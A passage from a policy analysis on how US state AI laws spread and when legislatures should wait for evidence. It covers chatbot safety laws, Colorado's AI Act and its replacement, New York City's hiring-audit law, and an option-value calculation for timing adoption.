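| Eventual adopters | Copying only, from 12 states | Copying only, from 16 | Outside influence only, from 12 | Outside influence only, from 16 |
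|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23 | 24 | 18 | 21 |
| 34 | 28 | 32 | 19 | 24 |
| 50 | 35 | 42 | 20 | 26 |

These forecasts for the end of 2027 range from 18 to 42 states. The 2027 count may not be enough to work out the ceiling either. If 23 states have a law by then, the ceiling could be 25 if there is a lot of copying between states, or 50 if there is only a little.

There is some evidence for both outside influence and copying. Gluck and Fryc write that shared concerns, such as well-publicised incidents involving chatbots, often drive the bills. Brennen adds that President Trump's December 2025 order, which every legislature could read at the same time, named child safety as a subject on which the federal government should not preempt state law. But most of the 2026 laws build on the first two, which suggests copying. If all 50 states will adopt, outside influence alone would also need an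 a of about 0.23 to explain the 2026 adoptions, close to the average of 0.24 that Boushey found for three policies with major federal grants or mandates behind them. No federal grant rewards a state for passing a chatbot law, so copying probably explains a good part of the spread.

### Event history analysis

The first two models treat states as interchangeable, so an official in Ohio can't use them to predict what Ohio in particular will do. Event history analysis, the method used in Berry and Berry's lottery study, estimates each state's chance of adopting a rule in a given year.

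DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, applied a version of it to 602 state policies from the 1950s to 2020. If P is the chance that a state without a policy adopts it this year, their model is, in words:

log[P/(1 − P)] = a baseline for the policy + the effects of the state's own traits + the effects of adoptions by similar states

DellaVigna and Kim measure similarity between states in several ways. For geography, they take the nearest third of the other states and check whether more of them have adopted a law than would be expected by chance, which gives a score from −1 to +1. If 16 states have a law, a state with five of them among its 15 nearest scores 0.01, because five is about what chance would produce. A state with ten of them among its 15 nearest scores 0.998. They do the same for states with similar populations and economies, states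 that vote similarly for president, and states where the same party controls both the governorship and the legislature.

They then estimate a weight for each score. For the 2010s, the weights were 0.42 for geography, 0.20 for population and economy, 0.48 for voting, and 0.64 for party control. A typical state had about a 5% chance of adopting a typical policy in a given year. The chance rose to about 9% if states run by the same party had adopted the policy in unusually large numbers and the other scores were zero. It was about 23% if all four scores were +1 and about 1% if all four were −1.

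These weights have changed a lot. Until the 1990s, geography was the best predictor and party control was unreliable. Since 2000, party control has been the strongest predictor. DellaVigna and Kim simulated the spread of an imaginary policy introduced by California. With the 1990s weights, the policy spread through the West, but with the 2010s weights it spread to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, while Utah and Arizona became less likely to adopt it. An official who still watches only the neighbouring states is therefore relying on an outdated predictor.

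DellaVigna and Kim don't treat the weights as proof of influence, but they found firmer evidence that party control affects which laws states pass. Since 2000, when one party has taken full control of a previously divided state government, the state has become more likely to pass that party's kind of law, but no more likely to pass bipartisan ones.

Chatbot laws broke the pattern by spreading faster and crossing party lines. At 5% a year, the 48 states without a law would have passed two or three in 2026, but they passed at least ten. The first two adopters were both Democratic states, so the model would have predicted that other Democratic states were likely to follow. But Brennen counts six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control. Party seems to have affected the laws' content more than whether states adopted them, since Republican-backed bills were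 more likely to include strong age checks and parental oversight.

Texas and the three other states without a regular legislative session in 2026 all meet in 2027, which is a reason to expect somewhat more adoptions than a curve fitted to 2026 would give.

### What makes a rule spread quickly

Amber Alerts took about a tenth as long to spread as licensing rules, and several researchers have tried to explain such differences by the policies' own features. Nicholson-Crotty argued in *The Politics of Diffusion* (2009) that policies spread fast when the public cares about them and they are not very complex. Legislators can win votes by acting on such issues at once, so they don't wait to learn how the policy worked elsewhere.

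*The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations* (Makse and Volden, 2011) studied 27 criminal justice policies that spread between 1973 and 2002. It found that a policy's chance of adoption depended on its complexity, its advantage over whatever it replaced, and its fit with past practice. These attributes also affected how much states learned from each other and followed their neighbours.

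Boushey's results show a similar pattern, with child-welfare policies spreading quickly and licensing rules slowly. But each group contained only three to eight policies, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

A legislator can explain a basic chatbot law in one sentence: the program must tell people that it isn't human, and it must send anyone who talks about suicide to a crisis line. All twelve laws on Tobey and colleagues' list require both. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk systems required companies to guard against discrimination in many kinds of decisions, and even its scope takes some time to explain. The chatbot laws gained ten followers in their first full year, while Colorado's law has gained none in more than two years.

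A state's overall activity on AI is a weaker guide to whether it will adopt a particular rule. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) analysed 385 AI bills introduced between January 2023 and October 2025. Bills were most common in Democratic-leaning states with younger populations and in rich states with Democratic governors. The researchers expected wealthier Democratic states to keep leading on AI policy, partly because they can afford the expertise. They also thought that conservative states gave low priority to transparency bills, in which they included bills on chatbots. Yet within months, conservative Idaho and Nebraska were among the first four states to follow New York and California on chatbots, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Introducing a bill is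 also much easier than passing one, so the study may reflect legislators' interests better than it predicts future laws.

A quick start doesn't mean a rule will spread everywhere. DellaVigna and Kim found that a typical state's yearly chance of adopting a policy rose from 3% in the earliest decades to 5% in the most recent. But the extra speed came from policies that reached 11 to 20 states within ten years, while the share that reached more than 20 didn't change. This is a reason to take seriously the lower ceilings on how many states will adopt chatbot laws, although these laws could spread further because both parties support them.

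All these figures probably overstate how likely a rule is to spread. Boushey included only policies that at least ten states had adopted, and DellaVigna and Kim excluded those with fewer than five adopters from their yearly estimates. Colorado's law wouldn't have qualified for either sample. Political scientists writing on a London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2016) call this a "pro-innovation bias" and warn that it can distort how important each cause of diffusion appears. An official whose state would be only the second to adopt a rule should therefore assume a lower chance of further adoptions than these averages suggest.

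### Three-strikes laws and self-driving cars

If salient, simple rules spread before anyone can measure their results, any correction must come after most adopters have acted. "Three strikes and you're out" laws are a good test of this, since few rules have been more salient or simpler. They impose a long sentence, usually life without parole, on anyone convicted of a third serious crime. California passed its version in 1994, a year after a man with two previous kidnapping convictions murdered 12-year-old Polly Klaas.

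*States are less likely to reform "three strikes" laws* (Cravens and Karch, 2015) reports that twenty-four states adopted such laws between 1993 and 1995. The laws could hardly have shown results by then, because their main effect is to keep people in prison after they would otherwise have got out, and that takes years to appear. A state's violent crime rate made no difference to whether it adopted a law, but conservative states and states with a prison officers' union were more likely to do so.

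Good evidence about the effects took much longer to appear. Iyengar (2007), published when California's law was 13 years old, found that the law had made the penalties for minor and serious third offences too similar. Among offenders who faced a third strike, the probability of committing violent crimes rose by nine percentage points. Some offenders also moved their crimes to neighbouring states with milder laws. Iyengar concluded that the law might not be a cost-effective way to reduce crime.

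Several states softened their three-strikes laws in the 2000s. California's survived repeated attempts at reform until voters changed it in 2012, 18 years after it passed. Cravens and Karch found that reform could spread too, since a state was more likely to change its law if its neighbours had. But states that used their laws heavily were especially unlikely to reform them if they had many private prisons or a prison officers' union. California's prison officers' union had helped pay for the signature drive that put three strikes on the ballot in 1994.

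Three-strikes laws therefore fit the prediction well, and they show that correction is also slow because a rule can create or strengthen groups that want to keep it. Something similar could happen with AI. California's second chatbot law, from September 2026, requires independent audits, so companies that sell audits will have a reason to defend it. So far, though, AI laws have been easier to revise than sentencing laws. Colorado's legislators cut back their AI law within about two years, before it had any results.

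State laws on self-driving cars have spread slowly and in pieces, as predicted for a subject that is complicated and rarely urgent for voters. Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of AI Is in the States*, examined a database of these laws from 2010 to 2023. Over that time, 18 states authorised testing on public roads, and Alabama exempted convoys of self-driving trucks in research projects from tickets for following too closely. Only five states passed laws on the privacy of data that vehicles collect, and two of those laws don't specifically mention self-driving cars. Mallinson and colleagues suggest that states may avoid copying privacy rules because they take so much time and expertise to write and carry out.

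A single curve would be hard to draw because the total depends on which laws count. It is high if every law that mentions self-driving cars is included, but five if only privacy laws are. Some states may also have passed no law because their traffic laws already allowed testing. Two cases can't establish a general rule, especially when their outcomes are known beforehand.

### When the rule changes as it spreads

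All three models treat adoption as a yes-or-no event, so they don't capture the differences among the twelve chatbot laws. All except New York's first law and Rhode Island's have stronger protections for minors. Colorado and Georgia require companies to try to estimate users' ages. Most of the laws with protections for minors require "reasonable measures" against harmful content. Connecticut goes further and forbids a company to offer a companion chatbot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

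Forecasting the provision under discussion therefore makes more sense than forecasting "chatbot laws" as a whole. Twelve states require a crisis protocol, but only two require age estimation. A legislature that wants to include age estimation would be joining few other states, even if all 50 required a crisis protocol.

The leaders have also passed new rules. In September 2026 California required chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an audit. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the same set of bills limits chatbot sessions. In October New York banned a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for under-18s, such as encouraging secrecy or suggesting that the chatbot has a real relationship with the child. Levy (2026) quotes Gluck's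 view in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that either approach could become a model when legislatures return in 2027. Gluck also warns that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, which could make the law hard to enforce.

A state that copies in 2027 will therefore have at least three models to choose from: the original laws of 2025, California's risk assessments and audits, and New York's list of banned features. If the next ten adopters split among them, a tracker may show ten more chatbot laws even though none of the three models has spread very far. Existing adopters could also strengthen their laws while the tracker shows no new states.

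None of the formulas includes a term for whether the rule works, so a useless law would get the same forecast as an effective one with the same early adoptions. The forecasts for 2027 also depend on decisions that legislators will make with very little experience, because only three of the twelve chatbot laws (New York's, California's and Hawaii's) were in effect by September 2026. The other nine start in 2027.

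## Checking whether the leader's evidence will arrive in time and be usable

A legislature that wants to see how a leader's chatbot law works before deciding on its own has to estimate when results will be available. The evidence lag is the time from when a leader enacts a rule to the first usable findings about its effects. It is usually much longer than the time from enactment to the effective date, which is what legislative trackers show.

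### Filling in a timeline

Whether the leader's evidence will arrive in time depends on six dates. The first is when the leader enacts the rule. The second is when the duties start, often a year or more later, so that companies can prepare and an agency can write detailed regulations. The third is when the agency brings its first case, which takes longer if the law includes a "cure period" in which companies may fix a violation before the agency can act. The fourth is when effects show up in data, and the fifth is when somebody publishes an analysis of that data. The sixth is when the follower's own legislature meets.

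Colorado's 2026 chatbot law is a good example because it will produce some data. Companies that run chatbots must send the state a yearly report. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the report must include any measures the attorney general needs to judge how well the safeguards work. Suppose legislative staff in Texas want to know whether they can use the results.

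| Stage | Where to find the date | Colorado's chatbot law, seen from Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Enactment | Bill history | Mid-2026 |
| Duties start | The statute and later amendments | 1 January 2027 |
| First enforcement | Agency statements, cure periods, court orders | Late 2027 (guess) |
| Effects measurable | How common the harm is, and what data exist | End of 2027 (guess) |
| Published evaluation | Whoever has the data and the money | Autumn 2028 (guess) |
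| Follower's next session | Legislative calendar | January 2029 |

The first two dates and the last are easy to look up. The other three are guesses, and staff should write down a reason for each. Enforcement, for example, may start gently. In a US Chamber of Commerce letter to the attorney general's office, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) quotes the office's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and complains that the promise isn't binding. The first year of data may therefore describe a law that the state was hardly enforcing.

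If the evaluation comes out in autumn 2028, Texas can use it in the session that begins in January 2029, about two and a half years after Colorado acted. If it is delayed until June 2029, the Texas session will be over, and the next regular one begins in January 2031. The same delay would set Texas back two years, compared with one year for a state that meets every year. If findings are equally likely to appear at any time, the average wait for the next session is six months where the legislature meets every year and a year where it meets every other year. The legislatures of Montana, Nevada and North Dakota also meet every other year. A governor can call a special session, but staff can't plan on one.

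Small risks of delay also add up. If each of the four future dates in the leader's state (start, enforcement, data and publication) has an 80% chance of holding, and the risks are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. So it makes sense to ask staff for a pessimistic date as well as a likely one.

The date when a rule's effects become measurable is the hardest to estimate because it depends on the harm. Anyone can check on the first day whether a chatbot tells users that it isn't human. Researchers need records on thousands of applicants to find out whether a hiring law has reduced discrimination. Suicides among teenagers who use companion chatbots are rare enough that a single state might need many years of data to detect a change.

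A baseline is also necessary. If nobody measured how chatbots in Colorado behaved before January 2027, the companies' reports can't show whether the chatbots improved. Comparing Colorado with a state that has no such law might not show it either, because a company may find it cheaper to run one version of its chatbot for the whole country. Teenagers in Texas would then get the same safeguards as those in Colorado, and the comparison would find no difference even if the law had helped both groups.

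### Colorado's first law never applied

Legislators elsewhere who hoped to learn from Colorado's law on high-risk AI systems waited two years and got no results. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It placed a duty of care on developers and on the companies using their systems ("deployers"), and required yearly impact assessments, which are written reviews of the harm a system might do. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* gives the original starting date as February 2026, which legislators later pushed back to 30 June 2026. Attempts at deeper reform failed in two regular sessions and a special session, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

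In March 2026 a working group appointed by the governor proposed a much narrower law. Before anyone had introduced it as a bill, the AI company xAI sued the state over the existing law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* records that xAI filed six constitutional claims on 9 April. One complaint was that the law banned algorithmic discrimination but exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The federal government joined on xAI's side on 24 April.

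Three days later the court paused enforcement with the state's agreement. The order bars the attorney general from investigating or penalising violations of the 2024 law or of any replacement passed in the same session. It covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues.

After two years of argument, Colorado replaced the law in two weeks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that senators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old law would have taken effect.

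The new law has no duty of reasonable care and no mandatory impact assessments or risk-management programmes, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* explains. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about somebody's job, education, home, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. Developers must give deployers documentation on the system's purpose and limitations. Deployers must tell people that they use the system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role in it, and the person can ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

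These duties start on 1 January 2027, but enforcement will take longer. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by that date. The office published a first draft in August 2026 and a revised one on 6 October, and held a public hearing on 26 October. xAI must ask for its injunction within 28 days after the rules become final, and had not done so by mid-November.

Suppose the attorney general adopts the rules on 31 December. xAI then has until 28 January. If the court takes three months to rule, companies can't be penalized for anything they did before mid-May. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, so the first case could hardly begin before July 2027. An evaluation based on just one year of enforcement would come out in late 2028 at the earliest, about four and a half years after Polis signed the first law. If xAI wins its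 injunction, there may be nothing to evaluate.

### What became of the similar bills

None of the four close copies of Colorado's law, in Georgia, Illinois, Iowa and Maryland, had got out of committee by the summer of 2025. Virginia's legislature passed a bill on high-risk systems early that year, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it, mainly because of the burden on business. In Texas, the sponsor of a broad bill replaced it with a much narrower one, which became law in June 2025.

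Connecticut's Senate passed a broad AI bill in 2024 and again in 2025, but it failed in the House both times. The state adopted an AI law in June 2026, less than three weeks after Colorado adopted its replacement law. According to Mills (2026), *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, the Connecticut law makes clear that using an automated system is no defence against a discrimination claim. Since October, employers announcing mass layoffs have had to disclose whether AI was a reason for them.

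Some of these states were not waiting for Colorado's results. Youngkin, for instance, would have raised the same objection if Colorado's law had taken effect on time.

### What a follower can learn from the drafting fight

States that waited avoided passing a law and then having to rewrite it. They can also learn a lot from Colorado's argument over the wording of its law, as long as they don't mistake that argument for evidence about discrimination.

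Colorado's experience shows which provisions are hard to defend politically. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes years of negotiation between groups that wanted more regulation and those worried about its cost, with many in the technology industry warning that companies would avoid the state. The Miami Herald reported that groups in favour of regulating AI also criticised the 2024 law. Legislators eventually dropped the duty of care and the impact assessments but kept notices, explanations and human review. A legislature elsewhere can expect similar opposition to the provisions Colorado dropped. But no company ever had to complete an impact assessment under the law, so nobody knows whether the assessments would have reduced discrimination or how much they would have cost.

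Crenshaw complains that the state has published no figures on what complying with the new law will cost businesses. The Chamber has an interest in high estimates, but it is right that a follower can't yet find an official one.

The lawsuit is useful in a similar way. A drafter in another state can see that the exemption for diversity efforts attracted a constitutional challenge and consider whether their own bill needs such an exemption. But the drafter can't tell whether the challenge would have succeeded, because the court hasn't ruled on any of xAI's claims.

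The most useful part may be the dispute over how much a system must influence a decision before the law covers it. Suppose a loan officer reviews a score recommending rejection, reads the rest of the file and rejects the application. Colorado's October draft presumes that the score influenced the decision, because the officer reviewed it and the decision agreed with it, but the lender can rebut this with evidence that the officer reviewed the file independently. Crenshaw objects that the presumption also applies to a careful officer who would have reached the same conclusion without the score. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for stronger privacy law, worries instead that many of the draft rules still let deployers avoid responsibility.

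*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares Colorado's rules with California's regulations on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027. California covers a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A system falls outside the rules if a person who understands its output reviews that output along with other relevant information and has the power to change the decision. The loan officer's score would probably be covered in Colorado but not in California.

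A follower will therefore be able to compare a broad definition with a narrow one from the same starting date. The comparison will be imperfect because California, unlike Colorado, also exempts smaller businesses. But counting how many companies say they are covered in each state would still be informative, and it wouldn't take years.

According to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, the Chamber asked for at least 12 months between Colorado's final rules and the first duties, and businesses in technology, banking and other industries made similar complaints at the October hearing. If the rules become final in late December, companies will have only days to prepare. A state that copies the law could avoid this by counting the compliance period from the date the rules become final, but that would lengthen the evidence lag for itself and for anyone watching it.

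### The European Union has postponed its rules too

A state that stopped waiting for evidence from Colorado might look to Europe, where the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also places special duties on high-risk systems. Most of the duties for stand-alone uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026.

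Researchers would need a year of data and some months to analyze it, so the first European findings on hiring systems are very unlikely to appear before 2029. That is too late for the 2029 legislative session in Texas, and legislators there could first use the findings in 2031, seven years after the EU passed the Act.

Broad laws may be more prone to delay than narrow ones, though two cases don't prove it. Colorado's law was delayed because its duties were expensive, opposition was organised and the regulations took a long time to write, and a broad law is more likely to face all three problems. A follower may therefore wait longest for evidence on the rules it is most uncertain about. Staff should treat a broad law's effective date as a forecast and recheck it every few months.

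### New York City's hiring law applied, but few employers took part

A rule can also take effect on or close to schedule and still produce little evidence. New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to score or rank candidates for jobs and promotions. They must tell applicants about the software, have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, and publish the results.

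The audits report an impact ratio, the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35/50, or 0.70. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the software. Publicity, or fear of a lawsuit, is supposed to make employers choose fairer software.

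The city adopted the law in December 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the first large check on whether employers obeyed the law. For this study, 155 student investigators looked at the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers, as an applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

The study doesn't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without an audit report were breaking the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have used it but decided that the law didn't apply, because it covers only software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's regulations, an employer that gives the software's score no more weight than the interview can consider itself exempt. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right. The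 researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit report isn't evidence of either compliance or non-compliance.

The published audits aren't a fair sample either. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.80. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains why the researchers suspect that employers published good results and withheld bad ones. A report that shows bias could help an applicant sue, whereas the city's fine for a first violation is at most $500, so a lawyer might well advise a client not to publish it. Eighteen good audits from 391 employers are consistent with hiring software that is nearly always fair and with software that is often biased.

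The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The low number may not mean that applicants had little to complain about, because three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline never reached the right department. The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies and found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance, where city staff had found one.

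Counting from December 2021, enforcement began after 19 months, the students' study appeared after two and a half years, and the Comptroller's audit appeared after four. The study and the audit covered compliance and enforcement, but neither measured whether applicants suffered less discrimination.

### Telling a failed idea from failed enforcement

New York's law requires employers to publish bias audits, on the theory that this will lead them to use fairer software. Researchers can test that theory only by studying employers that publish audits, and hardly any in New York have. A legislator therefore can't conclude from New York's experience that bias audits don't work.

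A little arithmetic shows how much low compliance hides. The effect of a rule across a city is roughly:

share of employers that comply × effect on those that do

Suppose that audits reduce discrimination by 20% at employers that comply. If 90% comply, discrimination in the city falls by 18%. If 5% comply, it falls by 1%, which nobody would notice. To detect an effect that is 18 times smaller, a study needs about 324 (18²) times as many observations. A finding of "no effect" in a city with 5% compliance therefore says almost nothing about what the same rule would do at 90%. (In practice, the employers that comply may also be the ones with the least bias to remove, which would make the citywide effect smaller still.)

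Some of the trouble comes from the text of the law rather than its enforcement, so a city that copied the text would have the same trouble. A better helpline wouldn't help an official prove that an employer gave a score too much weight. Changing the definition might, and so might requiring every large employer to file a short statement saying whether it uses such software and, if so, why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply. Colorado's draft presumption also tries to deal with this by putting the burden of proof on the company, which has the records.

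Before a follower draws lessons from a leader's disappointing results, it should ask how many organisations the rule covers, how many of those complied, how many the agency inspected, and how many violations it pursued. If the agency doesn't know how many organisations are covered, as seems to be the case in New York, the rule's wording probably needs work. If it knows who is covered but has inspected almost none of them, the results reflect weak enforcement, and a government with more inspectors might do better. If most organisations complied and the harm continued anyway, the idea behind the rule is in doubt.

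### When a trial makes a rule look better than it is

A leader's results can also overstate how well a policy would work elsewhere. The best evidence on this comes from China, where the central government often tries a policy in a few places before deciding whether to extend it nationwide. In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), the economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang collected records of 633 such trials between 1980 and 2020. The central government designed many of them to find out what worked, so they should have provided better evidence than a scattering of state laws.

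Wang and Yang found two kinds of bias. First, in more than 80% of the trials, the places that took part were richer than the rest of the country. Local officials' careers could benefit from a successful trial, which helps explain why the places chosen were rarely typical. Second, officials made more effort during a trial. Local governments spent more on the policy than they otherwise would have, and other places didn't match that spending once the policy became national.

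A central government that knew about both problems could discount the results, but Wang and Yang found that Beijing didn't fully do so. For example, a windfall from land sales in a trial area during the trial made the central government more likely to extend the policy nationally, even though the windfall had nothing to do with whether the policy was any good.

The American states that regulate AI first aren't typical, even though no ministry chooses them as trial sites and nobody promotes a governor for a successful pilot. California and New York are rich and have large legal staffs, and California is home to many of the companies it regulates. An attorney general whose name is attached to a new law also has a good reason to make its first year go well. If California's chatbot law reduces harm, that may be partly because the state has lawyers and investigators whom Wyoming lacks.

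The bias can run in the other direction when a leader enforces a law badly, as New York City did. In either case, a follower should find out what the leader spent, how many people worked on the rule, and whether they will still be there next year. It can also ask for results broken down by place or type of organisation. A rural county will learn more from what happened to small employers in upstate New York than from the statewide average. If the benefits appeared only where the agency concentrated its inspectors, the follower should expect to pay for inspectors too.

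### The technology may have changed by the time the results arrive

AI can change a lot in two and a half years. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments by trying things. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Those eight months were shorter than the time between the start of enforcement in New York and the students' study.

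A score on one test doesn't show how fast hiring software or companion chatbots change, and a company may keep an old product for years. But an evaluation published in 2028 will mostly describe 2027 products, and legislators who use it in 2029 will be writing rules for products that don't exist yet.

Some findings should still hold up well. The finding that employers withhold unflattering audits is about lawyers and incentives, so it would probably be just as true of better software, as would the finding that complaints don't reach the right office. Findings about how the technology behaves are likely to go out of date much faster. A study may find that a crisis protocol worked on the chatbots of 2027, but the next generation may follow it more reliably, or may be so much more engaging that users ignore the advice to call a helpline. The value of human review could also change, because a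 reviewer who catches many of a mediocre system's mistakes may stop looking closely at a system that is nearly always right.

For questions of this second kind, a quick test that researchers can repeat is often more useful than a thorough evaluation published once. Researchers could pose as teenagers in distress, hold the same scripted conversations with each of the main chatbots, and record how often each one offers a crisis line. This would take weeks, and they could repeat the test whenever a company released a new model. It wouldn't show whether fewer teenagers came to harm, but a legislature could run it just before its own session, without waiting for the leader to publish anything. If the legislature ran the first round before the other nine chatbot laws start in 2027, it would also have a baseline, which those laws' own reports will lack.

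## Calculating whether waiting pays

A government that waits for a leader's results goes without the rule in the meantime. A rough calculation can help it judge whether the results are likely to be worth the delay.

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described it in 1974 for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. The owner can build later but can't restore the wilderness afterward, so waiting can make sense even if building looks slightly better on average. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can postpone a factory should build now only if it expects more than a small profit. Laws are easier to undo than dams, though repealing one still takes some effort. Listokin (2008) extends the reasoning to public policy, including policies that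 are "sticky but reversible".

### A worked example for one state

Suppose a state is considering a rule on hiring software that another state already has. The figures below are only illustrations.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the rule is good | 0.6 | Guess, based on independent verdicts |
| b | Yearly benefit if it is good | $10 million | Guess until somebody measures it |
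| l | Yearly loss if it is bad | $14 million | Guess, perhaps from companies' own estimates |
| c | Cost of repealing it | $8 million | Partly a guess |
| H | Years before new technology makes it obsolete | 5 | Guess |
| T | Years until evidence is due | 2 | Timeline of the leader's rule |
| q | Chance that usable evidence arrives by then | 0.9 or 0.1 | Judgment, based on the timeline |

If the state acts now and the rule is good, it gains b every year for H years. If the rule is bad, it loses l a year. With evidence, the state repeals a bad rule after T years and pays c. Without evidence, it keeps the bad rule for all H years. On average, acting now is worth:

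pbH − (1 − p)[l(qT + (1 − q)H) + qc]

If the state waits, it gains and loses nothing for T years. If evidence then arrives, the state adopts the rule only if it is good. If no evidence arrives, the state knows no more than it did at the start, so it adopts the rule only if the average yearly benefit, pb − (1 − p)l, is above zero. Waiting is worth:

qpb(H − T) + (1 − q) × max(0, pb − (1 − p)l) × (H − T)

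Suppose first that evidence is likely to arrive, with q at 0.9. A good rule would bring in $50 million over five years, and a 60% chance of that is worth $30 million. A bad rule would stay in force for an average of 2.3 years and cost $32.2 million, plus $7.2 million for the likely repeal. A 40% chance of that total comes to $15.8 million, so acting now is worth $14.2 million. Waiting is worth $16.3 million, so the state should wait. Nearly all of the value of waiting comes from the chance that the evidence arrives and is favourable.

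If q is only 0.1, acting is worth $3.4 million and waiting $2.9 million, so the state should act. Both numbers are low because the state will probably never find out whether the rule works. For states that waited for results from Colorado's 2024 law, q turned out to be close to zero.

The calculation can be shortened because, after the second year, the state has the same policy whether it acted or waited. If the evidence is good it has the rule, if the evidence is bad it doesn't, and if there is no evidence it has the rule because the average benefit is positive. So the choice depends only on the benefit gained by acting now and the expected repeal cost avoided by waiting. Acting now brings in the average benefit for two extra years, which is 2 × $0.4 million, or $0.8 million. Waiting avoids an expected repeal cost of q(1 − p)c, which is $2.9 million if q is 0.9 and $0.3 million if q is 0.1.

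If the average yearly benefit is negative, the shortcut doesn't apply, and waiting always wins unless acting produces extra evidence.

### Which guesses matter most

The next table changes one input at a time. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Change | Act, q = 0.9 | Wait, q = 0.9 | Act, q = 0.1 | Wait, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 16.3 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Obsolete after 3 years | 3.4 | 5.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
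| Obsolete after 10 years | 41.4 | 43.5 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| Repeal costs 2 | 16.4 | 16.3 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Repeal costs 16 | 11.4 | 16.3 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 50% chance the rule is good | 5.3 | 13.5 | −8.3 | 1.5 |
| 70% chance the rule is good | 23.2 | 19.7 | 15.0 | 9.7 |

The number of years before the rule becomes obsolete changes how much is at stake. It doesn't change which choice is better unless the rule becomes obsolete before the evidence arrives or shortly after. If the rule will be obsolete by the time the evidence arrives, waiting is worth nothing.

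The cost of repeal matters more. If repeal costs $2 million, the state should act even though good evidence is probably coming, because a mistake would be cheap to correct. This is the main argument for drafting an early rule so that it is easy to undo.

The answer is most sensitive to p, the chance that the rule is good. With q at 0.9, the state should wait if it puts that chance at 60% and act if it puts it at 64% or more. Nobody can estimate that chance to within four percentage points, but the state can work out what evidence would change its decision. If independent verdicts are right 60% of the time, a second favourable one raises the chance from 60% to 69%, which is enough to justify acting.

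The formulas also show how much a study would be worth. If the state could learn today whether the rule was good, it would adopt the rule only if it was, and would gain $30 million on average. That is $13.7 million more than waiting is worth when q is 0.9. No study would settle the question completely, but one that partly answered it could still be a bargain at a few hundred thousand dollars.

The example assumes, optimistically, that the state will repeal a rule that fails. The UVA Batten School's *New Research Confirms States' Likelihood to Learn From One Another's Failures* describes a study by Volden, which found that states are much more likely to abandon a policy if similar ones have failed elsewhere, but only if they have highly professional legislatures. If the state would never repeal the rule, acting is worth only $2 million, and waiting is better in both cases. A legislature that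 rarely revisits its laws should therefore be slower to act, provided it would read the evidence before adopting a rule.

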